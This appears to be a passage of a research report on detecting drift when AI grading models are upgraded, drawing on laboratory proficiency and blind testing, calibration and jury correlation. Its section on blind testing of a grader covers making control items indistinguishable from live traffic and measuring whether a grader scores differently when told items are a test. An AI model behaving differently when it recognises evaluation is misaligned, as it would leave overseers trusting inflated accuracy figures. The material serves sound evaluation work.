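To test this explanation, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical lists of facts about each proposal. If missing knowledge caused the gap, the lists should have closed it, but they narrowed it by only 0.06 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lists of general facts about the research field, with no information about the proposal, narrowed the gap at least as much, so any effect probably came from the prompt's format.

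The facts were deliberately neutral and covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found. An expert's notes on those flaws might bring two versions into closer agreement, but the study did not include such notes.

### A check before deployment

Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 grader calls. The old and new versions each score a few dozen control items several times, and the team then asks three questions in order.

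| Question | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the grader lost resolution? | More than half the items get the same score, or separation is below 0.30 | Withhold the new grader |
| Has the order changed? | The rank correlation between versions is below that between repeated runs of either version | Rescore with the new grader, or keep the old one |
| Has the origin moved? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions | Calibrate |

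Separation is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed controls, divided by the standard deviation within those groups. It fell from 0.73 to 0.24 for Mistral but rose above 3 for both Qwen and Gemma. Separation alone is an unreliable alarm, because the faulty Mistral's separation fell below 0.30 in only 51% of random redraws of the controls. The share of items with the same score was a much clearer sign of the fault.

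About 24 controls were enough to classify a healthy grader, provided that they included both sound and flawed items.

With the thresholds fixed, the researchers tried the check on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The average control score fell from 5.96 to 5.25, so the new version was 0.45 SD stricter. Separation stayed high, at 3.11. With a score of 6 or more counted as acceptance, the two versions disagreed on 6 of the 48 accept-or-reject decisions (12.5%). The researchers concluded that calibration was the right action.

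The researchers then had both versions score 220 proposals from the pool. The shift was 0.73 SD, and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. The controls had underestimated this shift, though they had overestimated Gemma's. A second trial, on DeepSeek's move from a cheaper model to a more capable one, found a shift of 0.42 SD towards leniency. It also led to calibration, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison on the pool.

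Neither trial applied the second question in the table. On the controls, the rank correlation between single runs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was 0.85, while repeated runs of each version gave 0.89 and 0.92. Under the published rule, that difference requires rescoring, as do the differences for all three open-weight upgrades, including Qwen. The rule does not account for chance, so it would probably require rescoring after almost every upgrade. A team that adopts the check should first decide how large a fall in correlation would matter.

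The other thresholds also rest on little evidence. Zhang and Yang chose them by convention and wrote them into a formal rule only after seeing results from the open-weight upgrades. Nobody has yet tried the check on an upgrade that the researchers did not choose. Apart from the code samples, all the evidence comes from research proposals. Three upgrades are also too few to estimate how often each kind of change occurs.

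### What calibration can and cannot repair

Calibration converts old scores to the new grader's scale. The team scores the control items with both versions and uses isotonic regression to fit a curve that never slopes downwards. For example, controls that scored 6 with the old grader might average 5.3 with the new one, and those that scored 7 might average 6.2. An old 6 then converts to 5.3 and falls below a pass mark of 6, while an old 7 still passes.

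For the GPT upgrade, calibration cut the disagreement on the pool from 33% to 19%, or from 72 proposals to 42. The researchers had not preregistered that comparison. Their preregistered test was whether calibrated scores would select a top 30% closer to the new grader's choice. Calibration made no difference there, because a curve that never slopes downwards cannot move a lower-scoring proposal above a higher-scoring one.

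Among the invented proposals, B and C both scored 6 under the old weights but score 5 and 7 under the new ones. A conversion based only on the old score must give both the same result. It also cannot put C above A, as the new weights do. A is five points ahead of C on soundness and three behind on novelty, which puts A one point ahead with equal weights (2.5 − 1.5) and one point behind with the new weights (1.25 − 2.25). Zhang and Yang prove that if the items are varied enough, some pairs must reverse order whenever the new weights are not a simple multiple of the old ones.

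The pool results mostly agree with this. A straight-line conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the spread in individual score changes for both Qwen and Gemma. The Qwen result is weaker evidence because no conversion can remove random error, and the changes on individual proposals barely repeated when the researchers ran both versions again (a reliability of 0.25, where 1 is perfect). For Gemma the reliability was 0.81, so most of the reordering was real.

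Calibrating with badly chosen controls can widen the gap between grader versions. The old Gemma had given every control a score between 6 and 8, which is too narrow a range for fitting a line. The resulting conversion increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 SD to 0.74 SD. Controls drawn at random from the pool worked better. With 40 to 80 of them, calibration typically removed about 80% of Qwen's average gap, but even with 80 it removed only about a quarter of Gemma's.

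*LLM Judges as Raters* found a similar limit in essay scoring. One upgrade lowered scores on a Brazilian school-leaving exam by 133 points out of 1,000, which a school could have mistaken for a decline in its pupils' writing. Calibration against human scores reduced the drop to 0.1 points, but graders still disagreed about individual essays. The study recommends 30 to 100 human-scored essays for calibration. Detecting a shift can take fewer, as scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts in the study.

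Calibration can still improve a ranking that must combine old and new scores. In a simulation with Qwen, ranking by the old scores alone captured 78% of the proposals that full rescoring would have put in the top 30%. Mixing calibrated old scores with some new ones raised this to 83%. Using a more elaborate statistical model and 80 to 150 calls to the new grader raised it to between 90% and 94%.

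### Rescoring a whole benchmark

Rescoring everything avoids these complications if the team has saved the old responses and the new grader is cheap. SpeechMap, a project that measures how willingly AI models write contentious speech, replaced GPT-4o with Grok-4.1-fast as its grader, though no retirement date forced the change. Grading took up about a third of the project's spending, and the new grader cut the average cost per model from $9.91 to $0.66.

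The project rescored all 569,000 saved responses, from 269 models, and about 5% of the verdicts changed. The overall share of requests that models fulfilled hardly changed, from 63.76% to 63.62%, because thousands of changes in each direction cancelled out. The shares for individual models changed much more. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gained 10.6 percentage points and Google's Gemma 3 27B lost 8.0. Anthropic's average fell from 42.9 to 39.3, and several companies swapped places on the leaderboard.

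Subtracting the average shift from the new scores would have corrected almost none of this. SpeechMap suspects that the new grader accepts more of the messy answers from older and smaller models, which would change the models' ranking. Rescoring all 269 models would cost about $180 at the new grader's average price.

The project chose its grader by testing candidates against GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of responses. It then reviewed 60 responses on which the candidates broadly disagreed with GPT-4o and changed some of the reference verdicts towards the candidates' shared view, which made every candidate look more accurate. The test would be fairer if people labelled such cases without seeing any grader's verdict.

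Some benchmarks keep old and new scores separate. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses one set of graders for each version of its leaderboard and leaves old scores unchanged under the version that produced them. A benchmark's name does not always identify its grader. *JudgeArena* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 as the default grader in the settings for Arena-Hard 2.0, but Gemini 2.5 as the grader on its official leaderboard. Arena-Hard 0.1 used an early release of GPT-4 Turbo.

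The effect of replacing a grader depends on what it grades. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 99.6% of verdicts across 22 cybersecurity tasks, probably because questions with a fixed answer leave a grader little to interpret. Graders differ more when they have to judge quality. *MLIRBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about compilers, found that replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with the older GPT-4.1 raised nine models' scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points out of 100, though the top three kept their order. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which uses workplace tasks, reports that capable graders agreed on which systems were strong and which weak, but ranked those in the middle less consistently.

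### What pinning prevents

A team that pins its grader to a dated version can choose when to upgrade and can run a check first. For example, Scale Labs uses the January 31, 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini to grade Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions.

Pinning a model version cannot keep it available. *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, from the data company Snowflake, gave customers until May 1 to stop using Claude Opus 4 and two open-weight OpenAI models, after which requests naming them would fail. During the essay study, a provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones.

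Before the old version's retirement date, a team should therefore compare it with the new one and save its control items, a sample of recent responses and repeated scores from the old grader. This matters even more if the replacement comes from another company. When Zhang and Yang compared graders from different model families, the average score differed by up to 1.6 SD, and between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed.

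A dated model name also doesn't fix the hardware and software that run the model. Zhang and Yang treat their GPT results as descriptive partly because a provider can change both without notice. A pinned grader still needs continuous monitoring.

A team can avoid both retirement and unannounced changes by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. SpeechMap considered this but decided against it because it found outside hosts of open models unreliable, and starting up its own processors for every evaluation would have made it harder to save money.

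### How a pinned grader ages

A grader that never changes can become less accurate as the systems it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in fine-tuned graders, which are models with extra training for grading. They trained some graders on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each test item paired a right and a wrong answer to the same maths problem. The grader had to pick the right answer twice, once with the answers in each order, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

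The table gives the accuracy of two graders built on the same small model, Ministral 8B.

| Answers used in training | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| From older models | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| From newer models | 58.8% | 60.9% |

One study tested three base models with three training methods each. In all nine cases, the grader trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The grader's age does not explain all of this drop, because the same base models without any grading training also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the newer answers. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

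Retraining gives clearer evidence that old training data reduced accuracy. Graders trained on newer answers were better at judging them in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Their accuracy on older answers changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points, so they would usually be acceptable replacements. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects, the drop on newer answers was less than two points. The graders were all fairly small models, and a large general-purpose grader may lose accuracy at a different rate.

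The study also measured how much controls can overstate a grader's accuracy when they reuse training questions. One grader, built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, scored 81% on new answers to questions from its training set but 71% on answers to questions outside it.

As with Jiapeng Li's coding graders, a team cannot use frozen control items to detect whether a grader has become less accurate on the current system's responses, so it needs newly labelled responses from that system. If accuracy on those responses falls, the team can retrain the grader, but the retrained grader is a new version and needs the same checks as any other replacement.

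## Proficiency testing of laboratories

Proficiency testing, in which an outside organiser scores many laboratories on identical samples, can reveal errors that were present from the start. Control charts would miss these errors because they compare a laboratory's instruments with their own past results. Comparing two versions of a grader has much the same limitation.

Belk and Sunderman published the first large survey of this kind in 1947, after sending samples, including solutions of common substances in water, to about 60 hospital laboratories in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states. Eckfeldt, in *Proficiency Testing Schemes and Traceability*, counts seven substances, while Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2022), in *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, count nine. Ricós and colleagues report that on average 35% of the answers were satisfactory,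 about 50% were unsatisfactory and 15% were gross errors. Results were a little better for two of the most common tests. Doxiadis and Lehmann (2024), in *External proficiency testing exercises*, give 60 satisfactory and 43 unsatisfactory results for glucose, and 37 and 35 for haemoglobin.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) followed with a national survey in 1949, mailing samples to 650 laboratories. About 500 sent back results, which varied so much that CAP's board withheld them until it could find ways to help laboratories improve. The board also feared that people would use the results against pathologists. In 1951 CAP began to offer standard solutions of known concentration.

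### Compulsory testing in the United States

Participation in proficiency testing was voluntary until the 1960s. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) traces the legal requirement to the Medicare law of 1965 and the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967, which covered only certain laboratories. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) extended the requirement to all laboratories except those that perform only "waived" tests, which are simple tests such as blood glucose on a portable meter. MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing* notes that proficiency testing is the only outside measure of performance that CLIA requires.

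For most tests, a laboratory must take part in three rounds a year, with five samples each. It passes a round if at least four of the five results fall within a set limit. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the current limits, which the government adopted in 2022 and which have applied since January 2025.

| Test | Limit around the assigned value | Example of an acceptable range |
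|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 8% or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater | 92 to 108 for a value of 100 mg/dL |
| Haemoglobin A1c | 8% | 6.0% to 7.0% for a value of 6.5% |
| Haemoglobin | 4% | 13.4 to 14.6 for a value of 14.0 g/dL |
| Blood lead | 10% or 2 µg/dL, whichever is greater | 1.5 to 5.5 for a value of 3.5 µg/dL |

The older glucose limit was 10%. Even the new limits allow errors that matter to patients. Haemoglobin A1c reflects average blood sugar over several months, and 6.5% is the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes. A laboratory could report 6.0% for a sample at that threshold and still receive a full score.

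Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, regulators may respond to a laboratory's first unsuccessful performance by ordering training or technical help instead of imposing sanctions. They can sanction the laboratory right away if patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record, or it cannot show that it has tried to correct the problem.

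### A round from start to finish

*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* (Tkachenko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that the US Food and Drug Administration ran for 14 veterinary laboratories. The organisers blended healthy cattle liver until it was uniform and added 16 micrograms of lead per gram. They measured three randomly chosen portions twice each and used the average, 16.35, as the assigned value, meaning the value treated as correct. They shipped frozen portions overnight with a description of calves that had died after seizures, and gave the laboratories 21 days to report.

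In an ordinary round the laboratories know which substance to measure, but here they had to work it out from the case. Thirteen of the 14 correctly diagnosed lead poisoning. The other had technical problems and sent the lead measurement to an outside laboratory, which reported only 0.24 micrograms per gram. The participant ruled out lead because of that result.

Many schemes score each result with a z-score:

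z = (result − assigned value) / allowed SD

The organiser chooses one standard deviation for all laboratories, instead of using each laboratory's own scatter as a control chart does. By convention, a z-score between −2 and +2 is satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or more the laboratory should act by looking for the cause and correcting it.

The table applies this to five of the veterinary laboratories. The allowed SD of 1.6 micrograms per gram, about a tenth of the assigned value, is assumed for the example.

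| Laboratory | Result | Difference from 16.35 | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | −0.35 | −0.2 | Satisfactory |
| B | 15 | −1.35 | −0.8 | Satisfactory |
| C | 14 | −2.35 | −1.5 | Satisfactory |
| D | 13 | −3.35 | −2.1 | Warning |
| E | 11 | −5.35 | −3.3 | Action |

The real organisers accepted all five results. Toxicologists become concerned at about 5 micrograms per gram, so even the result from laboratory E led to the right diagnosis. With an allowed SD of 3, laboratory E's z-score would have been −1.8. Choosing the allowed SD is the same kind of decision as choosing the allowable error in the sigma metric.

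### Three sources of the assigned value

The assigned value matters just as much. Eleven of the 14 laboratories reported their results per gram of wet liver, and their median was 14, well below the organisers' assigned value of 16.35. Eight of the 11 used a mass spectrometer, and their median was 14.5. Only Laboratory E used flame atomic absorption, an older technique.

| Laboratory | z from the organisers' value (16.35) | z from the median of all (14) | z from the peer group's median |
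|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| B | −0.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| C | −1.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| D | −2.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| E | −3.3 | −1.9 | 0 |

Laboratory E fails by the first standard and passes by the second. It looks perfect by the third because it is the only member of its peer group, so its result is compared with itself. A group of one is too small to use in practice, and Peterson and colleagues put the minimum for a stable average at about 20 laboratories. But comparison with a larger peer group also fails to reveal any bias that the group shares.

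Only the first column measures closeness to the truth. In clinical schemes, the best assigned values come from reference methods, which are slow, highly accurate procedures performed by a few specialised laboratories. Many common tests have no reference method. A reference value is also misleading if the test sample is not commutable, because a laboratory can then measure patient samples correctly and still get the test sample wrong.

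*Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) shows how large this effect can be. New York State sent laboratories liquid and freeze-dried serum to test for creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. Results for the liquid serum had an SD of 11.2% of the average and formed a single bell curve. For the freeze-dried serum, the SD was 33.1% and the results fell into two clusters. For sodium, the scatter was 2.0% with both materials. Eckfeldt warns that some laboratories have adjusted their instruments to get the "right" answer on processed samples and so made their patients' results less accurate.

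Using the consensus of all participants as the correct answer is cheaper, but it works only if most of them are right. As a safeguard, US rules require agreement from at least 80% of ten or more expert "referee" laboratories, or from at least 80% of all participants. An organiser must try both before leaving a sample ungraded.

Comparing each laboratory with a peer group that uses the same method avoids much of the trouble with processed samples, because the processing should affect them all in the same way. In a 2019 round run by the American Academy of Family Physicians, 24 laboratories with one model of analyser averaged 3.91 million red blood cells per microlitre for one sample, and any result from 3.68 to 4.14 passed. Today's 4% limit would narrow that range to between 3.75 and 4.07. But a fault shared by the whole group also shifts the group's average, so no laboratory fails because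 of it.

CAP has tried to move away from peer groups, with little success. Eckfeldt recounts that in about 1993 a CAP committee began to grade every laboratory's glucose results against a single target. A marketing executive at a large manufacturer thought this was unfair to its method and urged its US customers to leave the CAP programme. By about 1998 CAP had returned most regulated tests to peer-group targets. It then tried giving two grades, one against the peer group for regulators and one against a reference method for the laboratory's own education. Most committees dropped the second grade in 2002 because some regulators had begun to use it to penalise laboratories.

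Reference values work for haemoglobin A1c. In a 2019 survey, CAP sent out human whole blood and graded the results against a reference method with a limit of 6%, which is stricter than today's legal limit. For other tests, peer-group grading can hide large differences between methods and instruments. Ricós and colleagues describe four years of a Spanish programme that used commutable samples and reference values. Of 18 common tests, only creatine kinase and potassium agreed closely enough across methods and instruments.

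### Special handling of test samples

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, some laboratories found ways to score well that had nothing to do with their everyday work. Peterson and colleagues list four: measuring test samples several times, reporting the average, giving the samples to the best analyst, and comparing answers with other laboratories before sending them in. Rej cites a survey in which laboratory staff described special treatment of test samples as common.

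Averaging repeated measurements can let a laboratory pass proficiency testing even when its single results are often inaccurate. Suppose a glucose method has no bias but an SD of 6%. About 18% of its single results will miss the true value by more than the 8% limit, and the laboratory should fail 23% of its rounds. If staff measure each test sample four times and report the average, the SD falls to 3% and the laboratory passes more than 99.9% of its rounds. Patients' blood is still measured only once, so their results are no more accurate than before. Averaging does not remove bias, but a laboratory can hide its bias by copying the answers of a more accurate laboratory.

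CLIA prohibits these practices, including sending test samples to another laboratory. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, explains that staff must test the samples alongside patients' samples and the same number of times. A rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition* also requires the analyst and the laboratory's director to sign a statement that staff did so.

Even staff who sign honestly know which samples are tests, because test samples usually arrive in different containers, some need dissolving first, and staff often have to flag them in the computer so that it does not create a patient record. Tkachenko and colleagues point out that a laboratory that knows which substance is coming can clean its instruments and prepare fresh standards beforehand. But in Rej's experience, some laboratories did worse on test samples because handling them was outside the normal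 routine.

### Blind and open testing compared

In blind testing, the organiser disguises the test sample as ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a national study from 1977 that sent laboratories both open and blind samples. The laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on the blind samples. In 1985 the US Centers for Disease Control published *Crisis in Drug Testing*, a blind study of laboratories that screened urine for drugs. It concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

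Rej gives a more exact comparison from New York, though the samples were unannounced rather than blind. The state posted four sets of samples for testing blood gases, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide, on a fixed schedule, and inspectors brought a fifth set on a surprise visit. Laboratories averaged 91.6% on the posted samples and 87.6% on those brought by inspectors. Preparation should help with blood gases, because staff can recalibrate the analyser or replace its electrodes before a scheduled round, so a four-point difference is modest. Laboratories that did well by post also tended to do well during inspections.

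Another New York study found an even smaller gap. Inspectors took portions of patient samples that more than 200 laboratories had already measured and reported, so the laboratories could not have treated them specially. The state then measured the samples again with reference methods. For cholesterol, 88% of the laboratories' original results were within 10% of the reference value, compared with about 85% in open proficiency testing. For theophylline, an asthma drug, every laboratory that open testing had marked as substandard was also unreliable on patient samples. The open scores were a fair guide to routine work for both tests, at a time when CLIA's ban on special handling was new or not yet in force.

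The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has run a large blind testing programme since 2015. A separate quality division invents cases with false names and addresses and submits them through the police property room. The laboratory aims for blind cases to make up about 5% of each section's work. By the end of 2018 the division had submitted 973 cases, and analysts had completed 901, all satisfactorily.

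Analysts recognised 51 of the cases as tests, or about 6% of those meant to stay hidden. In the drugs section the figure was 11%. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and some blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. Analysts recognised other tests because a gun came from the laboratory's own collection or because the fingerprints were "too good". Analysts get a gift card if they spot a test and explain how they did it, and pay a dollar if they mistake a real case for a test. The quality division uses their explanations to make its tests harder to recognise, and its staff have learned to write messily or with the wrong hand.

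The perfect record is weaker evidence than it appears. Forensic biology had completed only 16 blind cases, and a section that got 17% of its cases wrong would still have a 5% chance of completing 16 without an error. The definition of "satisfactory" is also generous. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 cases up to June 2021 in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases and never made a false match or wrongly ruled one out. But when two items came from different guns, examiners answered "inconclusive" 74% of the time, which the laboratory counts as acceptable. The organisers had deliberately made some comparisons difficult. Open tests seldom include such items, so they are a poor guide to how often examiners fail to reach a conclusion.

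Blind cases in Houston also exposed a fault unrelated to measurement. On one drug submission, the supervisor and the analyst both missed a ticked box requesting that the packaging be checked for fingerprints. The laboratory then added a third check. An open test that arrives with its own instructions would not have tested whether staff noticed the request.

### What three rounds a year can detect

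Suppose a laboratory's glucose results have an SD of 2% and become too high by a constant amount. The table shows how often the laboratory would still pass a round under the 8% limit, if the errors on the five samples are independent.

| Steady error | Single results outside the limit | Chance of passing a round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 96% |
| 6% | 16% | 82% |
| 7% | 31% | 51% |
| 8% | 50% | 19% |
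| 10% | 84% | 0.3% |

A laboratory that reads 6% too high has a 55% chance of passing all three rounds in a year. Staff who check the results as well as whether the laboratory passed would find the error at once. The average of five results has an SD of only 0.9%, so an average error of 6% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Peterson and colleagues therefore recommend that organisers warn laboratories whose results are drifting towards failure.

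Proficiency testing can easily miss short faults. Rounds are about four months apart, so if a fault begins at a random time, the next round is two months away on average. Organisers then have up to 60 days after the deadline to send scores to the government, and some laboratories have had to test a new set of samples before receiving the report on the last. The bad creatinine reagent in Nanjing was in use for one day. With three testing days a year, the chance of a round falling on that day would have been less than 1%. Even then, the fault might not have shown up in processed test samples, just as it did not show up in the controls.

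Faults that last for months or affect many laboratories are easier to find. Ricós and colleagues describe ten years of a Belgian programme that uncovered bad reagent lots, corroded parts in analysers and wrong reference values in manufacturers' leaflets. Proficiency testing is also well suited to finding a calibration that has always been off.

Some evidence suggests that taking part in proficiency testing improves laboratories. When New York introduced proficiency testing for two reproductive hormones, the average score rose within four months from 80% to 91% for one and from 85% to 97% for the other. Part of the gain came from laboratories that stopped running the hormone tests. However, a 1973 analysis by the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, found no meaningful change in overall accuracy over two years.

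### Blind testing of a grader

A grader receives only the text of each request, so it cannot prepare for a scheduled round or consult a colleague. The people and software around it can still give control items special treatment, often by accident. A script for scoring controls might retry unreadable replies that the live system would drop, or use an outdated copy of the prompt. It might also take the majority of three verdicts when live responses get only one. If each verdict has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority is right about 90% of the time, so the control chart overstates the live grader's accuracy.

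CLIA's principle that test samples should be treated like patients' samples applies to automated graders with little change. Control items should enter the same queue as live responses and go through the same prompt, model settings and parser. The team should list them in a separate record that the grading software cannot read, and use that record to exclude them from the live totals. At Houston's rate of 5%, a product with 4,000 responses a day would need 200 control scorings a day. Most of the labour that makes blind testing expensive in a laboratory is unnecessary here, because copying text is easier than faking a police submission.

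The control items must also be indistinguishable from live traffic. Old dates, discontinued products, missing conversation history and unusually tidy formatting could all reveal them, as neat handwriting did in Houston. A team can check by mixing 100 control items with 100 live responses and asking a person or another model to sort them and give reasons. Guessing would give about 50% correct with an SD of 3.5 points, so a score well above 57% would mean that the items contain clues. The team could then use the sorter's reasons to identify what to fix.

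The newer Qwen grader in Zhang and Yang's study recognised some of the research proposals, but this does not show that recognition changed its verdicts. A team can measure such an effect by scoring the same 200 control items twice, once disguised as live traffic and once with a note that they are a test. If 5% of verdicts normally differ between repeated runs, the difference in pass rate has an SD of about 1.6 points. A 5-point gap would then be strong evidence that the note affects the scores, but a 1.5-point gap would be equally strong evidence only with about 2,200 items.

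## Several graders scoring the same responses

The closest equivalent of a proficiency test is to give several graders the same saved responses. Yang and colleagues did this in their July 2026 audit, which covered eight graders from two model families. Four were different sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and four were successive releases of MiniMax M2, which its developer offers through an API. Some tests also included two models from other families, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro.

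In three of the four datasets, the grader picks the better of two responses, so guessing would be right half the time. LLMBar has 419 pairs designed to mislead a grader, PandaLM has 894 pairs on a wide range of instructions, and the Chatbot Arena sample has 1,997 pairs on which users voted. In the fourth, Judge's Verdict, the grader rates 200 answers to technical questions on a three-level scale.

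| Dataset | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 | Best grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

No grader was best on every dataset, and one Qwen3 model was no better than another grader on two of them despite being almost twenty times larger. Moving up from the smallest Qwen3 model was the only upgrade that clearly helped, and it raised accuracy on LLMBar to 61.7%. Consecutive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the paired datasets.

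The audit also tested whether graders reacted to irrelevant changes. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses in LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 changed its choice on 32.0% of pairs and the MiniMax graders on 11.7% to 14.7%. Verbosity bias, measured with harmless padding text, was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 and about 0.13 for MiniMax. More accurate graders changed their choices less often when the order was swapped, with a correlation of −0.957 across the eight graders. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a grader that changes its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders.

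Position effects also matter for paired control items. If the better response always comes first, an update that makes the grader favour the first response will look like an improvement. Teams should therefore score each pair in both orders.

### Why a jury gains so little

Some teams combine several graders into a jury and take the majority verdict. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when two or three graders are wrong, which happens on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of items. If the three always err on the same items, the majority is still wrong on 20% of items, so the second and third graders do not improve accuracy.

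Real juries fall between these extremes. Yang and colleagues model them by giving each item its own chance of receiving a correct vote. These chances follow a beta distribution with parameters p(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1), where p is a single grader's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between graders' errors. The chance is the same for every item when errors are uncorrelated, and is close to 0 or 1 for almost every item when the correlation is near 1. For graders that are each wrong 20% of the time, the model gives these results.

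| Correlation between errors | Majority error, three graders | Majority error, nine graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.4 | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The audit's juries were mostly near the bottom of this table. When one model voted repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the correlation between its votes on LLMBar was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Independent votes would have lowered its accuracy, because it was wrong more often than right and a majority vote amplifies the more common answer. Estimates of a jury's accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, while estimates that accounted for correlation were off by less than one point. Juries of different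 models also did worse than independent voting would predict.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same effect in nine graders from seven model families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent graders is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

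where n is the number of graders. With nine graders and an average correlation of 0.391, it is 9 / 4.13, or 2.2. Even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or 2.6.

The jury was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a team would need labels to know which member was best. Unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they seem, because 9.1% of them were wrong, whereas only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the graders had made errors independently. Asking the graders to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors.

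More accurate graders can share more of their errors than less accurate ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several juries on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for graders.

| Jury | Average accuracy of members | Correlation between errors | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
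| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The graders came from three companies, but their errors were still not independent. The mixed jury had the most independent errors but was less accurate than the three strong graders alone, so independence is a poor reason to add weak graders.

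Ignoring the correlation between graders can also make a team overconfident when it compares two systems. If ten graders each score the same 100 pairs, averaging the votes on each pair before testing for a difference is safer than treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that treating the votes as separate made a difference look statistically significant in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

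### Errors in the human labels

Some of the apparent correlation may come from wrong labels. Suppose two graders make independent mistakes on 5% of items, and 3% of the human labels are wrong. On most of the mislabelled items, both graders give the right answer and are both marked wrong. Their measured error rate is 7.7%, close to that of the three strong graders above, and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.33 even though their actual mistakes are independent.

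Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of labels at random and found that the correlation among ten weak graders hardly changed. That check is less reassuring for strong graders, because wrong labels make up a much larger share of their apparent errors. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2, which Hossain and colleagues used, because language models supplied some of its labels. Still, wrong labels do not explain all the shared errors, since Kohli's nine graders were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

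Disagreement among people also limits how well a grader can be measured. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On PandaLM, the best grader reached 0.753 and people reached 0.920, so graders could still improve. On Judge's Verdict, the best grader reached 0.620 and people reached 0.562. Labels this uncertain cannot show whether a new grader is better than a careful person.

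A grader can also agree with labels by relying on the wrong cues. On five public datasets, Chen and colleagues predicted 55% to 67% of the paired labels using only surface features such as length. In RewardBench, choosing the shorter response matched the label on 59.7% of pairs. If an update makes a grader favour short responses, the grader could agree with such labels more often while its judgement gets worse.

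### Disagreement as a sign of drift

Shared errors are less of a problem if the team only wants to know whether a grader has changed. Suppose two graders score the same 1,000 live responses every day and disagree on 10% of them, equally often in each direction. Worse responses should lower both pass rates, while a change in one grader would shift the gap between them. The gap has a standard deviation of √(0.10 / 1,000), or 1 percentage point, so a 5-point drift would be noticeable within a day, without any human labels. Graders that share more errors disagree less often, so the gap varies less.

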